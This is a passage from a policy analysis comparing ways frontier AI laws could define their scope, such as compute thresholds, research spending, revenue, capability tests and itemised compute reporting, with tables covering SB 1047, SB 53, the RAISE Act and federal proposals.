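A law could also apply to companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they say a law could count spending on compute alone.

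Under a spending rule, regulators wouldn't have to divide exploration between models or settle the questions that make training compute hard to define. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a regulated model discovers a better architecture, the developer uses it to train a new model below the compute threshold, and that model discovers another. Does the law cover the later models because of where their designs came from? Whether a spending rule applies wouldn't depend on the answer. It would also matter less if states answered differently, which is increasingly possible. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law.

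Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that don't come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithmic secret, which a foreign government could steal and use to train its own models. Companies find such secrets through exploration, and a thief would avoid most of the compute this takes. A law that applies to the whole company can require it to guard its secrets.

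In the earlier comparison, developer A spent $1.14 billion on research compute but stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP in its final run, while developer B spent $278 million and exceeded 10²⁶. Unlike a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, a $1 billion spending rule would probably cover A and leave out B, unless B's salaries and other research costs were very large. The spending rule would easily have covered OpenAI in 2024. Z.ai and MiniMax spent far less than $1 billion on research compute, though the rule would also count their other research costs.

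Spending is easier to check than a list of experiments, but it still isn't simple to measure. A large technology company would have to separate AI research from its other research. Even for MiniMax, which disclosed its research compute, published analyses seem to disagree about the total. A company that owns its chips may also report lower spending than one that rents chips for the same work.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have avoided the last problem by pricing compute at average cloud rates. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train at those rates, according to AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

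Later bills moved from the cost of a model towards the size of its developer. New York's original RAISE Act, as DLA Piper (2025) describes it, covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 had no money threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal proposal from an American advocacy group, again uses spending, combined with a compute threshold.

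| Law or proposal | Compute condition | Money condition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Training the model cost over $100 million |
| RAISE Act, original version | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Over 10²⁶ operations | None |
| SB 53 as passed and RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
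| ARI | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million in the past year on training AI models |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

Only the last two money conditions would count much of the exploration. Proxy runs and failed runs involve training AI models, so ARI's total should include them, whereas RAISE's original test counted only frontier models. But ARI's proposal also requires a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would still miss developer A.

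When a law covers only models that meet both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, falling prices raise the amount of compute a model can use before the law applies. At the earlier estimate of $126 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 1047's cost threshold would have made no difference at first, because any model above 10²⁶ FLOP would already have cost more than $100 million. Once compute per dollar had doubled, the law would have covered only models trained with more than about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount $100 million would then have bought. This protects small companies as chips get cheaper, but it also exempts more capable models. Casper and colleagues would avoid the problem by covering any model that meets either threshold.

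Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue to cost or compute. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in AI startups, and they argue that revenue is the best sign that a company can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is easy to audit, hard to disguise, and available before training if the law uses the previous year's figure. But the choice of threshold is as open as the choice of multiplier. Appenzeller and Perault cite a Texas proposal that sets it at $100 billion and a Colorado one that sets it at $5 million. Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer's research. New York's legislators first chose compute spending because most AI developers didn't yet have significant revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

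A company might try to stay below any of these limits by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the revenue of affiliates under common control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), describes a clause telling courts to look past corporate structures a developer had set up to unreasonably limit its liability.

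Distilled models are harder to cover, because a small company that distils a powerful model may have little revenue and spend almost nothing on research. The original RAISE Act tried to cover distilled models if their compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but MultiState notes that the final version dropped them. Even the original clause would have missed a copy like DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama if it counted only the final training, which cost a few thousand dollars.

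California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings that open SB 53, stating that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer either. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they would want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that restrictions on using or possessing models would work without international cooperation.

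### Testing capabilities or designating models

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues for defining frontier models by what they can do, because a compute threshold can put models with identical capabilities under different rules. A capability test would treat the two models in the ledger alike. It would cover a follower's low-compute copy if the copy was good enough, and it would not cover a model just because its developer had wasted 90 units on bad ideas.

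The European Commission can designate a model below the AI Act's compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its training data and compute, its benchmark results, and how many businesses and other users it has. The annex sets no weights for these criteria, which gives the Commission flexibility but makes its decisions harder to predict.

The main weakness of a capability test is that nobody can run it before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are most likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer could test checkpoints before training ends, but that would still be too late for a law like California's, which applies from the start of training.

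A capability rule can also discourage the research it depends on, because a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers legal duties. Official tests would reduce this problem, but a government can't test every model closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* therefore defends compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, but with a threshold that slowly rises. That would spare startups, but efficiency gains would make a rising threshold outdated even sooner than a fixed one.

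A test's result also depends on how much compute the model uses to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. A model might stay below a capability limit with one minute per question and exceed it with an hour. The rule would have to specify how much compute the model can use in the test, and users with more money could run it with more.

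The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, another model can fall out of the category while remaining just as useful for an attack. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid this, but experts would have to agree on the list and on how to measure each item.

In the United States, officials already seem to decide case by case. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't plan for unwritten criteria, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. Congress may soon replace this practice with written rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would set up official evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR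 Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

ARI proposes starting with compute and spending, reviewing the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, and moving to a capability-based definition once the government has a workable one. This order makes sense because regulators would learn how to test models before the law's scope depended on the results.

### Reporting compute without attaching duties to it

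Casper and colleagues designed their itemised report to support a threshold, but a regulator could require the report without one. For each activity, the developer would explain its purpose, show the calculation, and say whether it relied on open resources, estimates or the exemption for safety work. The total would not trigger any testing or safety duties.

If the report covers the whole company, shared research can have its own line. For the two models in the ledger, it would look like this:

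| Activity | Compute |
|---|---|
| First model: training, synthetic data and evaluations | 9 |
| Second model: training, synthetic data and evaluations | 9 |
| Discarded full-size run | 5 |
| Shared experiments | 15 |
| **Total** | **38** |

Nobody has to decide how much of the 15 units belongs to each model. Moving an experiment from one line to another doesn't change the total, which an auditor could compare with cloud bills and chip records. Developers would have less reason to hide experiments than under a threshold, though they might still understate them if they expected legislators to use the figures to set a threshold later.

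Such reports would show how quickly exploration is growing and how much energy it uses. ARI proposes a related system for monitoring the automation of AI research. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter and report important changes within four business days, and the government would publish a combined summary each year. The quarterly reports could also include a breakdown of compute. Confidentiality matters because a list of experiments can reveal what a company is working on. Casper and colleagues also warn that sharing sensitive information with regulators carries security risks.

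However, a report doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and a quarterly one may arrive after the model's release. The law would also still need a rule for who has to file. A spending threshold, the obvious choice, would leave out small projects with unusual designs. Moshi, the project with the most informative record so far, would not have had to report anything, because all its compute would have cost about $6.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, far below ARI's $100 million.

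The measures suit different purposes:

| Measure | Purpose it serves best | Available before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute, as in current laws | Choosing which models to examine first | Yes, as an estimate | Misses more capable models as efficiency improves |
| All of a project's compute | Measuring the resources behind a model | Only partly | Treats near-identical models differently; developers can move research to other projects |
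| Final run times a standard multiplier | Rough energy estimates where records are missing | Yes | No single value fits; as a threshold, it adds nothing |
| Developer's research spending | Overseeing large laboratories, including their internal research | Yes, from past or planned spending | Misses cheap copies by small companies |
| Developer's revenue | Sparing companies that can't afford compliance | Yes, from the previous year | Misses well-funded laboratories with few sales |
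| Capability tests or designation | Deciding which models need safeguards | No | Can discourage testing; results depend on the compute allowed |
| Itemised reporting | Tracking exploration and energy use | No | Doesn't restrict dangerous models; needs another rule to decide who reports |
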